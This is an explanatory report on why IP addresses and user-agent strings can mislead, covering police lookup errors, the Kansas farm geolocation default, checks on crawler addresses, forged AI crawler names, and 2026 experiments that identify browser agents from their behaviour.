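| Add eight hours for GMT | 23:13:46 | 11:13:46 |

The investigator overlooked "PM", so the time in the request was wrong by twelve hours. Police visited a home in the next county. They already had a named suspect and soon realised that the occupant had no connection to that person.

Copying mistakes were more common and sometimes did more damage. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 describes a child exploitation case in which one digit of an IP address changed when staff moved information between computer systems. Police arrested two innocent men and seized their devices. The men denied involvement, the police found nothing suspicious, and the online activity continued after the men were released. A later check showed that the correct address belonged to a different subscriber.

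In another case, someone typed the wrong day and month into a request. Police searched a family's home, and social services separated two children from their parents for a weekend. The error came to light when the family's solicitor received the data and the account holder questioned it. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from IOCCO's successor, describes a similar mistake. An officer selected 2019 instead of 2018 when requesting a customer's details, and police arrested the wrong customer.

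Sometimes the police made a correct request but the provider's records were wrong. In one case from 2016, a force tried to avoid a mistake by looking up the same IP address at two different times. Both lookups returned the same name and house, but the broadband provider had recorded the wrong house number when the customer signed up, so both results were wrong. The second lookup helped check the time but gave no independent evidence about the house.

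The police noticed that the subscriber's details differed from the electoral roll, but went ahead after learning that children lived at the address. They arrested the homeowner at work. His denial was credible, so an officer re-examined the data and found the subscriber's name at a different number in the same street.

A fault in a provider's computer system could affect many investigations at once. In early 2013 one provider began storing all its records in GMT, but the instructions for officers on the system that answered police requests still specified local time, so its answers were an hour out during British Summer Time. The fault was discovered in May 2014, when an officer urgently looking for a vulnerable person also telephoned the provider, and a manual search there produced a different subscriber.

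By then police had searched three wrong homes and arrested one person. Forensic examination of the computers seized in the first search, in September 2013, found nothing incriminating, and IOCCO criticised the police for not questioning the data at that point.

A correct lookup can also mislead. In a 2016 fraud investigation, the records led police to the person who had set up the Wi-Fi at a local event. Police interviewed this person before realising that someone else had used the connection. The Ninth Circuit identified the same problem in Gonzales's case, where the records showed the right subscriber but not who had used the connection.

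IOCCO recommended that police copy IP addresses and times electronically, compare results from several addresses or times, check the original records, and look for supporting evidence before a search. Supporting evidence can be difficult to find in child protection cases, where an IP address may be the only lead. Looking for it also takes time, and police are reluctant to wait if children live at the property. IOCCO says this is why serious errors were relatively more common in child exploitation cases. It also warned against assuming that technical evidence is always correct.

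### The farm at 38°N, 97°W

The British police asked the internet provider who had used an IP address, but other people relied on commercial databases that estimate where an address is. Some of them went to a farm near Potwin, Kansas. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell* describes a 360-acre property owned by 82-year-old Joyce Taylor, whose nearest neighbour is a mile away.

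MaxMind sold the location data. When it knew only that an address was somewhere in the United States, its database returned a default point at 38°N, 97°W. NZ Herald reports that this point was in the front yard of the farmhouse. Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm* (2016) reports that more than 600 million addresses were assigned to it, about one in seven of all possible IPv4 addresses. About 5,000 companies used MaxMind's data.

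Location was the step that failed, because the database gave exact coordinates for IP addresses it could place only somewhere in the United States, and people treated those coordinates as precise. From 2011, people telephoned or came to the farm, convinced that Taylor or her tenants were behind online crimes. According to Splinter, they included federal marshals, tax collectors, police officers and angry strangers. Business Insider's *This company made a decision in 2002 that's making life miserable* reports that police used the data to trace suspects despite MaxMind's warnings. Homes in Atlanta and Virginia had similar problems because they stood at regional default points.

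Nobody at the farm knew the cause until the journalist Kashmir Hill searched MaxMind's database in 2016, found the IP addresses and called Taylor. MaxMind's co-founder said the company had not known that its choice of default locations was causing problems. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces Wikipedia's account, MaxMind moved the default point to the middle of a Kansas lake and settled a lawsuit over the property in September 2017. Nobody lives at the new point, but it is no better evidence of where an IP address is.

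Strike 3 used geolocation more cautiously. It needed only a rough location to choose a court, and it relied on Comcast to identify the subscriber.

### How often such errors happen

These cases show that an IP address can lead to the wrong person, and how, but they can't provide an error rate. IOCCO counted 1,101 errors of all kinds in 2016, including many with telephone numbers, and classed 29 as serious. It put the serious error rate at 0.004%, which implies a denominator of roughly 700,000. That figure evidently covers telephone data as well as IP addresses, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often an IP address lookup fails.

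The count also depends on people noticing errors and reporting them. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016) shows a 20% rise in errors in a year, from 998 to 1,199, but the office found the change hard to interpret because authorities reported most of the errors themselves. Police noticed some mistakes only because the household clearly didn't fit, for example because an elderly woman with no connection to the suspect lived there. In another case, a series of coincidences seemed to support the wrong address, and police discovered the error only after arresting the householder.

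Three of IOCCO's investigations come closer to measuring the effect of a wrong time, because someone compared the original results with corrected ones or checked whom they had affected:

- **Five hours out.** Investigators repeated 101 lookups with the correct time, and 10 gave a different name and address. Police had already searched ten homes using the original results, but none of these was among the ten wrong addresses, and officers had found incriminating material in every one.
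- **One hour out, through a police error.** Of 85 incorrect requests, two returned people unconnected with any investigation.
- **One hour out, through the provider's change to GMT.** Of 98 disclosures that the provider identified as potentially wrong, 94 gave a different result when repeated. In 31 of these, the original search had found no subscriber at all.

The proportions range from about 2% to 96%, and the five-hour error changed a much smaller share of results than the provider's one-hour error. IOCCO does not explain the difference. Some providers reassign addresses more often than others, and the provider with the GMT fault may have counted only the disclosures it already had reason to doubt.

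The American lawsuits don't provide a rate either. Strike 3 filed nearly 2,000 in thirteen months, and many settled or ended early. The lawyer the D.C. Circuit appointed to argue against the company said it had never pursued a case to judgment. A subscriber might settle because he copied the films or because he didn't want his name in a lawsuit about pornography, so a count of settlements doesn't show how many subscribers copied them.

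## Checks of claimed user-agent strings against source addresses

When a crawler visits a site, the owner can see its IP address and the name in its user-agent string. Anyone can copy the name, but the address of a completed connection is much harder to fake. The owner can therefore test the name by checking whether the company it refers to uses that address.

The test works only if the company has said where its requests come from. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do this for their crawlers. No company can do it for an ordinary browser, because people run it at home, at work and in cafés.

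### Why browsers name one another

Browser makers began using each other's names in user-agent strings so that servers would send their browsers working pages. WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string* starts with Mosaic, an early browser that sent the string `NCSA_Mosaic/2.0 (Windows 3.1)`. Its rival Netscape sent `Mozilla/1.0 (Win3.1)`, using a code name short for "Mosaic Killer". Netscape could display frames, which split a page into separate panes, and Mosaic could not, so webmasters set up their servers to send frames only to clients whose string contained `Mozilla`.

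Microsoft's Internet Explorer could display frames too, but servers didn't send them because its name wasn't Mozilla. Microsoft got round this by starting the browser's user-agent string with Mozilla and putting the browser's name in brackets after the word "compatible". WebAIM's first example is from version 2 of Internet Explorer. Leenheer's article *A brief history of the User-Agent string* gives one from version 1 and dates the practice to 1995.

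Later browser makers did the same. Konqueror's developers added "like Gecko" to the Linux browser's user-agent string so that sites would send it pages reserved for Gecko, the software Firefox uses to draw pages. Apple built Safari from Konqueror's engine, Google built Chrome from Safari's, and both companies kept the older names, so the Chrome string in the town's log has six names for one browser.

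By 2015, many sites still applied old workarounds to Internet Explorer, even where it no longer needed them. Microsoft wanted its new browser, Edge, to avoid these workarounds, so Edge 12's user-agent string included the names Chrome and Safari, although Leenheer points out that Edge's engine descended from Internet Explorer's. Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on the open-source code behind Chrome and shortened "Edge" to "Edg" in the string so that sites would not apply their workarounds for the old Edge to the new one.

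To protect privacy, browsers now also leave out some details and send fixed values for others. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) reports that Safari on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 chip sent a string describing a Mac with an Intel processor. An inaccurate string is therefore no sign of deception, and people with different machines often send identical ones. Of the 4.6 million requests collected for the study, 37% named the same version of Chrome on the same version of Windows.

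### How to check a crawler's name

Google (2006) recommended a check for Googlebot, the crawler behind its search engine, that uses the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS is the internet's directory, and clients mostly use it to find the address for a host name such as example.com. It also has reverse records, which give a host name for an address. Google still uses the same example:

1. The log shows a request in Googlebot's name from 66.249.66.1.
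2. A reverse lookup of that address returns the host name `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`, which ends in a domain that Google owns.
3. A forward lookup of the host name returns 66.249.66.1, the address in the log, so the request passes.

The forward lookup is necessary because whoever controls a block of addresses can enter any host name in its reverse records. Someone who controls 203.0.113.7 could give it the host name `crawl-203-0-113-7.googlebot.com`. But only Google decides which address that name resolves to, so the forward lookup would not return 203.0.113.7. The host name also has to end in the right domain, because the owner of example.net could create `googlebot.com.example.net` and make both lookups agree.

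In 2006 Google recommended this method instead of a public list of addresses. It now also publishes lists, and suggests them for sites that need to check many requests automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity publish lists too. Most entries are ranges, and a site owner has to check a request's address against the exact range.

*AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (HUMAN Security, 2025) describes requests that fail this check. OpenAI uses the name ChatGPT-User for pages that ChatGPT fetches during a user's conversation. Its address list for that name included 40.84.221.208/28 and 40.84.221.224/28, which together cover 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239. HUMAN Security recorded more than 14,000 requests in ChatGPT-User's name from 40.84.221.0, which differs from the listed addresses only in its last number but is outside both ranges.

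The check must also use the list for the specific agent named in the string. OpenAI has separate lists for its GPTBot crawler, its search crawler and ChatGPT-User. Google uses different host names for its ordinary crawlers and for fetches triggered by users. A request that names Googlebot but comes from a host ending in `gae.googleusercontent.com` has a Google address, but Googlebot does not use such hosts.

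The date matters too, because the lists change. An early version of Google's instructions listed one file of addresses for fetches triggered by users, a later version listed two, and the current version lists three. A site owner who checks an old log against today's list may get the wrong answer, just as police can get the wrong subscriber when they look up an address with the wrong time.

### What sites find when they check

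Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* describes the results of such checks on 23 September 2026. Fastly sells a firewall for websites, and the sample was the traffic of customers who use its bot-detection service. It counted about 6.3 million requests for private files that named an AI bot but failed the address check. They came from nearly 10,200 addresses. The most common target was the .env file, where an application may keep its passwords and access keys.

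One campaign sent 94% of these requests from about 1,600 addresses, nearly all at a single cloud provider. Each address sent roughly 3,700 requests. They tried the same 96 file names on more than 100,000 sites. Most of the addresses also switched among exactly twelve AI bot names, and the names in the day's traffic belonged to competing organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. An outdated address list could make a genuine crawler fail the check under its own name, but it wouldn't explain why one machine also used competitors' names. The name switching and the choice of files are together much better evidence of forgery than a failed address check alone.

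The 6.3 million figure is of little use for estimating how often an AI bot's name is false, because Fastly left out impostors that read ordinary pages and published no total for genuine bots. Fastly does say that most AI bot traffic on its network is genuine. It has a commercial interest in the problem, since it recommends a rule for its own firewall in the post.

Fastly wrote the post after GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* reported similar forgeries. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, found 824 addresses that sent forged crawler names between 28 July and 23 August 2026. The forged string for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, was identical to the real one, so comparing the strings could not have distinguished them. None of the 824 addresses was on the address lists published by the companies named. One forged name, Google-Extended, could be recognized as false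 without an address check because no Google crawler sends it. Site owners put that name in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Google's AI training.

An older academic study gives totals as well as failures. Li, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Good bot, bad bot*, built "honeysites", websites that exist only to attract and record automated visitors. They put 100 of them on domain names that had never existed before, and told nobody about them. From January to August 2020 the sites received 26.4 million requests from about 287,000 addresses. No ordinary user had a reason to visit, so Li and colleagues could treat the visitors as bots without having to detect them first. They then used methods such as reverse DNS lookups to check the requests that named a search engine's crawler:

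| Crawler named | Requests | Passed the check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 233,024 | 210,917 | 90.5% |
| Bingbot | 77,618 | 77,574 | 99.9% |
| Yandexbot | 4,894 | 4,785 | 97.8% |
| Baidubot | 2,284 | 61 | 2.7% |

The share for Baidubot follows from the counts. The paper prints 0.026%, which appears to be a slip.

The share of requests that pass the check also differs widely between sites. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*, Duane Forrester checked two weeks of logs from his new website. Of 799 requests claiming to come from Googlebot, 107 passed, or 13%. Forrester runs a business that measures how AI systems use web pages, and his sample was one small site. Googlebot's share was 90.5% on the honeysites, which were also new, so a site's age doesn't explain the difference. Scanners may have become more active since 2020, or the two kinds of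 site may attract different visitors. Either way, a site owner can't use another site's logs to estimate what share of their own crawler traffic is genuine.

### When a crawler's name comes from an unlisted address

The check has four possible results, because the string may name a crawler or a browser, and the address may or may not be on an operator's list:

| | Address on an operator's list | Address on no list |
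|---|---|---|
| **String names that operator's crawler** | The operator's equipment sent the request | An impostor, or a genuine crawler at an address the list omits |
| **String names a browser** | The operator's equipment sent the request without naming the operator | A person, a script or an agent |

A failed check is hard to interpret because an operator's address list can be incomplete. Suppose a site receives 950 genuine requests and 50 forged ones in a crawler's name. If 2% of the genuine requests come from addresses missing from the list, 19 of them fail along with the 50 forged ones, and 72% of the failures are forgeries. If 10% come from missing addresses, 95 genuine requests fail, and only 34% of the failures are forgeries. Site owners usually don't know the real numbers because they can't see which addresses an operator has left out.

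HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, examined two weeks of traffic to its customers' sites in July 2025 and classed 5.7% of requests made in the names of 16 AI crawlers as forged. For ChatGPT-User, an average of 10.1 million requests a day passed the address check and 2.0 million failed. Nearly all of the failures came from the same Microsoft Azure network as the genuine traffic. HUMAN Security concludes that attackers chose that network to blend in. But Azure rents machines to anyone, and requests from a new OpenAI machine on that network would also fail if the list of OpenAI's addresses did not yet include it.

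The daily counts suggest that the requests that failed the check were forged. Genuine ChatGPT-User traffic varied between roughly 9 and 12 million requests a day, while the number that failed stayed close to 1.99 million. If unlisted OpenAI machines had been serving real users, that number should have varied with use too.

The evidence is weaker for individual addresses. All three near misses that HUMAN Security gives end in .0, including 40.84.221.0. Some organisations protect privacy by replacing the last number of an address with 0 before storing it. If that happened to some of these records, a genuine request from 40.84.221.210 would appear under 40.84.221.0 and fail the check. HUMAN Security does not say whether its records hold complete addresses.

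Forrester investigated 20 requests to his own site that had failed the check. All 20 claimed to come from CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, which publishes a large collection of web pages often used to train language models. None came from an address on Common Crawl's list. Four addresses had host names belonging to someone else. The other 16 had no reverse record, so his program marked them as unverifiable instead of forged. He then searched Common Crawl's public index and found no page from his site in the three latest monthly collections. Registration records showed that the addresses belonged to ordinary rented hosting in several countries.

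Forrester concluded that all 20 were impostors, and he is very likely right. The index is the most useful of these checks because it records what the crawler collected and does not depend on the address list. The cheap hosting is weaker evidence, since any machine outside Common Crawl's own network could be on it. He could not determine whether the 24 failures in Perplexity's name were also impostors, because Cloudflare has reported that Perplexity also fetches pages from undisclosed addresses.

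A site can also create false alarms by keeping an old copy of a complete list. GreyNoise advises companies to make someone responsible for each list and to fetch it again on a schedule.

### When the name and the address agree

An impostor that copies ClaudeBot's user-agent string still can't easily receive replies at Anthropic's addresses, so a pass is strong evidence about which operator's equipment sent the request. The evidence is weaker if the operator's list includes shared hosting, because another customer of the same host could pass by copying the string. HUMAN Security describes a scraping campaign that used more than 10,000 addresses belonging to one content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many others. The campaign probably ran on short-lived programs that the network hosts for its customers. If an AI company had run its crawler on the same service and listed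 those addresses, the scraper could have passed by copying the crawler's string.

A pass does not identify the instructor, since a fetch by ChatGPT looks the same in the log whichever user asked for the page.

A match with Google's lists may not even identify the operator. Some addresses in its lists for user-triggered fetches serve websites that other companies run on Google's cloud. Google gives the example of a site that fetches a news feed when one of its users asks for it. The request comes from a Google address, but the other company wrote the feature and the user chose the feed.

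A user can also send an attack through a genuine service. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that someone used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a web request. DataDome sells bot protection and gives few details of the case. But such a request would pass the address check, because OpenAI's equipment would have sent it.

Passing the check verifies one request, and a crawler's visit may involve many addresses. Li and colleagues put each client's address into the links on the pages it received, so a later request showed which address had first been given the link. Of about 1.25 million requests with such links, 42.8% came from a different address than the one in the link. Most of these probably came from crawlers that find links with one group of machines and fetch the pages with another.

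Forrester adds that a confirmed fetch doesn't show what happened to the page afterwards. The operator may have used it in an answer or to train a model, or not used it at all.

### When the string names a browser

A site that checks source addresses only when the user-agent string names a crawler will miss an agent that runs Chrome on its operator's servers and sends Chrome's usual string. The site can look for such agents by comparing every address in its log with the operators' published address lists.

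If the address is on no list, the way the client opens an encrypted connection can sometimes show that the user-agent string is false. In the TLS protocol, the client first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between programs. Chrome also adds random placeholder values, which simple scripts in 2020 did not. Li and colleagues found that 10,041 of the 12,148 addresses that sent a Chrome user-agent string did not send these values. Of the 18,085 addresses that sent a Firefox string, 17,819 did not match Firefox, and most of those matched a standard library for the Go programming language.

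Together these make 27,860 false names out of 30,233, or 92%, although the paper gives 86.2%. Some clients were easier to identify because their programmers had misspelled the name of the User-Agent field, so the server received both a false browser name and the real name of a Python library.

The 92% applies to websites that people did not visit. On an ordinary site, many requests naming Chrome come from people using Chrome, so the share of false names would be lower. A match with Chrome is also weaker evidence than a mismatch, because an agent that controls an ordinary copy of Chrome opens connections as Chrome does. The test can expose a script that copied the string, but not an agent using the real browser.

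Van Boxem and colleagues tried to detect bots from ordinary server logs, without TLS data. Their main method flags a user-agent string if it names a known bot, does not start with "Mozilla/5.0", or names a browser or operating system that has been out of date for at least two years. One string in their logs, for Firefox 47 from 2016, accounted for 11,401 requests. The same string appears as an example in Mozilla's documentation and in a scraping library, so programmers probably copied it.

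The researchers tested the method on human traffic from a university's teaching site and bot traffic from a website set up as a trap. It flagged 67.6% of the bot requests and 3.0% of the human ones. Checking against lists of known bots identified between 8.4% and 18.1% of the same bot requests, so most of those requests didn't use a name or address on the lists.

The results also show how strongly an up-to-date browser string suggests a human. The method left 32.4% of bot requests and 97.0% of human requests unflagged, so a bot request was about one third as likely as a human request to go unflagged. If bots send half of a site's requests, an unflagged request still has a 25% chance of coming from a bot. That figure could be higher or lower on other sites, because students who submit work through a teaching site probably have newer browsers than the general public, and bots that visit a trap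 may be cruder than those that target a particular site.

Agents that run on a user's own computer leave even less to check. DataDome notes that such an agent has the user's IP address. If the water company's engineer asked an agent in her laptop's copy of Chrome to open the town's report, the server would log her home address and Chrome's usual string. The agent's operator can't publish a list of these addresses, because they belong to its customers' internet providers. Unless the agent signs its requests, for example with Web Bot Auth, neither the address nor the string distinguishes its requests from the engineer's.

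## Experiments that classify known clients by their request patterns

An agent working in the water company engineer's own browser may still click, scroll and type differently from her, and may send requests at a different pace. In 2026 several research groups tested whether such differences are enough to identify a visitor. They sent agents, scripted bots and people through websites where they knew who or what had made each visit, and trained programs to identify the visitor from the recorded behaviour.

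Three of the groups report at least one program that made no mistakes. But these programs chose from a short list of clients whose visits they had trained on, and they relied mostly on data collected by code in the page, which an ordinary server log doesn't include.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each visit to one of several categories. Researchers first convert each visit into numbers, called features, that measure the same things for every visit. If a client requests four pages, at 0, 3, 7 and 10 seconds, the features could include the number of requests (4), the time from first to last (10 seconds) and the median gap between them (3 seconds). Other features describe the settings the client offers when it opens an encrypted connection, how long each key is held down, how far each scroll goes, or how often a click follows a scroll.

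The researchers label each visit with the client that made it, train a classifier on some of the visits and test it on the rest. Many of the classifiers use decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a visit's features, such as whether the median gap between requests is over two seconds, and each path through the questions ends in a label. Training selects questions that separate visits with different labels well.

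These experiments usually report an F1 score for each client, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of visits labeled as that client that came from it, and recall is the share of the client's visits that were labeled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that the classifier found every visit by the client and gave its label to no others.

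### Six agent frameworks on a test website

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested six agent frameworks, the software that connects a language model to a browser: the open-source AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and agents running Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each visited a seven-page website 30 times, with instructions to open the pages in a fixed order and do one short task on each. Thirty people followed the same procedure, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each.

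The pages were designed to reveal differences in how agents read a site. One had a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel. Another had a quiz whose answer buttons had hidden labels that contradicted the visible text. A third showed its confirmation message 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click.

Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of data. The last column of this table leaves out the crawlers and follows from the scores they report for each client:

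| Data | How a site gets it | Number of features | Average F1, all ten clients | Average F1, six agents and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | Ordinary log | 9 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Connection settings | Extra recording as the connection opens | 36 | 0.744 | 0.635 |
| Request headers | Log with extra fields | 35 | 0.790 | 0.699 |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | Code in the page | 108 | No data for crawlers | 1.000 |

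The study is known for its 100% accuracy with all the features combined, when the classifier correctly labelled all 210 visits by agents and people. But the classifier also reached 100% using only the behaviour recorded in the page, so the other data added nothing measurable. The paper's conclusion includes crawlers among the clients that the combined features identified, although the combined test left them out.

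A site owner with an ordinary log has only the request times, and the classifier using these was worst at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.542. Connection settings and headers were weak evidence for telling the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents apart, because all three set up their connections in almost the same way. The classifier never identified a Gemini visit correctly, whether it used request times or connection settings and headers.

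Headers did reveal some frameworks. Chrome normally adds headers that describe what a request is for, and 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of these headers that a real browser wouldn't send. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, one header contradicted the user-agent string about which browser was in use. The Combined Log Format records the user-agent string but not the other headers that revealed these frameworks.

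The recorded behaviour was often even more distinctive. Skyvern and AutoGen filled in text fields with almost no key presses. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer, and the other four agents skipped the page with the delayed message in all 30 visits. These are strong clues on a website with hidden buttons and text fields, but the town's page about its water supply has neither, so an agent reading it would leave far fewer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may depend on a site's design.

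Accuracy also depends on the length of the visit. After three requests, the average F1 using all features combined was only a little over 0.6.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used tasks closer to ordinary browsing. Seven agents booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum on a website made for the study, with about 1,000 visits by each agent. The seven included OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus, along with Skyvern and Browser Use. The human comparison consisted of 546 visits by 56 undergraduates, each of whom did every task three times. (That would make 504 visits.)

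Code in the page collected all the features, including 418 that described the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 that described behaviour. The classifier had an F1 of 0.82 with the browser and computer features alone, 0.9994 with the behaviour features alone, and 1.0000 with both.

Typing helps explain the high scores. The agents entered text in several ways:

- **Pasting.** ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac.
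- **Very fast typing.** Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys, Browser Use 5.3 and Skyvern 9.5. Skyvern's published code shows that it inserts a long text directly and types only the last 20 characters.
- **Filling the field directly.** Claude for Chrome did this by default. When the instructions asked for real keystrokes, it typed with less than a millisecond between them.

The students typed much more slowly and less evenly than the agents, and often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one. Their pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked.

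These habits partly depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 for behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for the flight booking. Almost any real website is a new task for a classifier trained in a laboratory, so these scores probably predict its performance there better than 0.9994 does.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with the bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan. Cloudflare completely blocked one of the seven agents, Manus, while the classifier detected all seven. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it probably identified itself. The comparison favours the classifier because it had trained on hundreds of visits by the same agents to the same site. Cloudflare's free controls are mainly for known crawlers and assistants, and they have to work on all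 kinds of websites.

During the same test, Cloudflare blocked some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic and Perplexity, while Claude for Chrome and Comet continued their tasks on the researchers' computers. One agent's requests can therefore reach a site from both the company's servers and the user's computer.

### Shopping visits by people, bots and agents

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, studied the narrower question of whether a language model is taking part in a visit. Some websites now want to admit agents and keep out scripted bots, which can submit requests without paying to run a model. The study recorded 720 visits to a test shop, where each visitor had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice in the cart. Twelve people made 72 visits, six scripted bots made 432, and three agents made 216. Half of the bots imitated people or agents.

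The server's own records gave these medians:

| | People | Scripted bots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in a visit | 14 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Time from first to last request | 39.42 s | 4.37 s | 43.55 s |
| Gap between requests | 0.586 s | 0.395 s | 3.220 s |

The agents' visits lasted about as long as people's, so a site owner would have trouble separating the two by duration alone. The gaps between requests differed more. People's requests tended to come in bursts with longer pauses in between, while half the agents had a typical gap of more than three seconds. A plausible reason is that an agent often waits for its model to choose the next step.

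But medians don't show how much the groups overlap. To calculate a likelihood ratio for a three-second gap, an analyst would need to know how many people also leave a gap that long. Xu and Li call the timing patterns "unreliable indicators because they are easy to alter".

The classifiers used 40 features. A few, such as the number of requests and the gaps between them, could come from a server log, but most required code running in the page. One bot used no browser and produced no page data, so Xu and Li left its 72 visits out of the test. They trained four types of classifier on two of the shopping tasks and tested them on the third, rotating the tasks. They kept four of the twelve people out of training so that the human visits in the test came only from people the classifiers had not been trained on.

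A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, labelled all 600 test visits correctly. XGBoost, another tree-based method, mistook 7 agent visits for bots. Two simpler methods made the opposite mistake: logistic regression labelled 47 bot visits as agents, and a support vector machine labelled 46 that way. None of the four methods mislabelled a person's visit.

All 47 errors by logistic regression came from the task with the wireless mice, where they amounted to 39% of the bot visits. If the researchers had tested logistic regression only on the other two tasks, it would have had a perfect score too.

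### Recognising people or recognising machines

A classifier can separate people from agents by recognising the computers they use, even if both behave the same way. All 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues used the researchers' laptop, which kept the volunteers' addresses out of the records. The high human scores for connection settings (0.966) and headers (0.952) may therefore reflect that laptop more than the people using it.

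Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing features that might reveal the machine or network, including the user-agent string and the number of source addresses. The human score fell to 0.836 for connection settings and 0.938 for headers. The order in which clients listed encryption methods also split the six agents into two groups, and they concluded that this probably reflected the host machines' processors, not the agents' software. The results from mouse and keyboard behaviour remained perfect, which is better evidence that people and agents acted differently, although the human recordings still came from one laptop.

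In the study by Wang and colleagues, the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. Atlas ran only on a Mac, and all its visits had the same browser features. Adding browser features raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.97 on flight booking, the hardest new task. But the same students and test machines had already appeared in the other two tasks, so the classifier may have been recognising the computers. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents outside the study may well have identical browser features.

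Xu and Li avoided part of this problem by testing their classifiers on people who were not in the training data. But their volunteers also used their own devices, and the features included screen and window sizes, which could have helped the classifiers separate the volunteers from the automated visits.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had people and agents use the same two computers to rule out differences between machines. They calculated a TLS fingerprint for each connection, which is a short code derived from the encryption settings the client offers. People using Chrome produced three different fingerprints. Claude for Chrome and Selenium, an older tool for automating browsers, produced the same three, so the fingerprints did not distinguish a person from an agent using the same browser on the same machines.

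Fayolle and colleagues report that they could still distinguish all six of their agents from people by also using headers and data collected in the browser. ChatGPT's agent was easier to distinguish because it ran in the cloud on an older version of Chromium and had a TLS fingerprint that no other client shared, though that fingerprint could change with the next update.

### The framework and the model inside it

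The agents' habits come largely from their frameworks. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier still told them apart without error. Two agents that use Anthropic's models also entered text differently. Claude for Chrome filled in text fields without keystrokes by default, while the Claude agent that Kang and colleagues tested, which works through a computer's mouse and keyboard, typed its text key by key. An analyst who had learned to recognise one of these agents could miss the other.

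Models can also be told apart when they use the same framework. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues ran 14 models through Midscene.js, a framework that shows the model screenshots of a page, and set them research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. Code in the page recorded clicks, scrolls and key presses. A classifier identified the model from these actions with an average F1 of 0.75 over four sets of tasks, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Scores for a single model on a single set ranged from 45% to 96%, the figure given in the paper's summary.

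Timing gave the strongest clues, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. These pauses also depend on the computers that run the model, so its timing might look different when another company hosts it. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the processor type or server location.

A classifier trained on visits through Midscene.js did little better than chance on the same models in Browser Use, and vice versa. Training on both frameworks brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An analyst who knows the framework, has labelled examples from it and can put code in the page may therefore be able to narrow down the model. The town's log would not be enough, because the method relies on actions within the page. Even with those actions, the average F1 was only 0.27 after the first ten were recorded.

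### Clients that the classifier has never met

These scores come mainly from closed-set tests, in which every visitor belongs to a category the classifier was trained on. Suppose a classifier was trained to recognize seven agents and human visitors, and the engineer's assistant is an eighth agent, released last week. The classifier has no category for the new agent, so it will label the visit as one of the seven agents or as a person.

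The classifier may also assign a client that is not on its list to one of the listed categories with high confidence. Its scores for the eight categories add up to 100%, so a score of 90% for Browser Use means that the visit resembles Browser Use far more than it resembles the other seven. The score doesn't compare the visit with clients that are not on the list. Wang and colleagues state that their classifier is not designed to identify unseen agents. Kang and colleagues didn't test theirs on newly released agents or on new versions of the six agents, and they expect its accuracy to decline as the software changes.

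Researchers can let a classifier answer "unknown" when a visit doesn't resemble any known client closely enough. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data. They measured how often the classifier rated a visit by the missing model as less familiar than a visit by a known one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The score was somewhat above 0.6 for most models, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks.

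ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on its visits, but it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets when it was left out of training. Its visits apparently looked more like those of the known models than the known models' own visits did. A high score in a closed-set test therefore doesn't indicate whether a classifier will detect a new client.

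These experiments are of limited use as evidence because they provide likelihood ratios only for the clients they tested, and real sites receive requests from many clients that nobody has measured. Operators can also make one client imitate another, so a match with a known pattern doesn't rule out other sources.

### Testing visitors with questions

A site can also give visitors a task that is easy for language models but hard for scripts. Palisade Research tried an early version of this in 2024 with a honeypot, a decoy server, and looked for language-model agents by their replies and speed. When a honeypot visitor replies as a language model would, researchers usually cannot confirm that it was one, so they cannot calculate how often the test is wrong.

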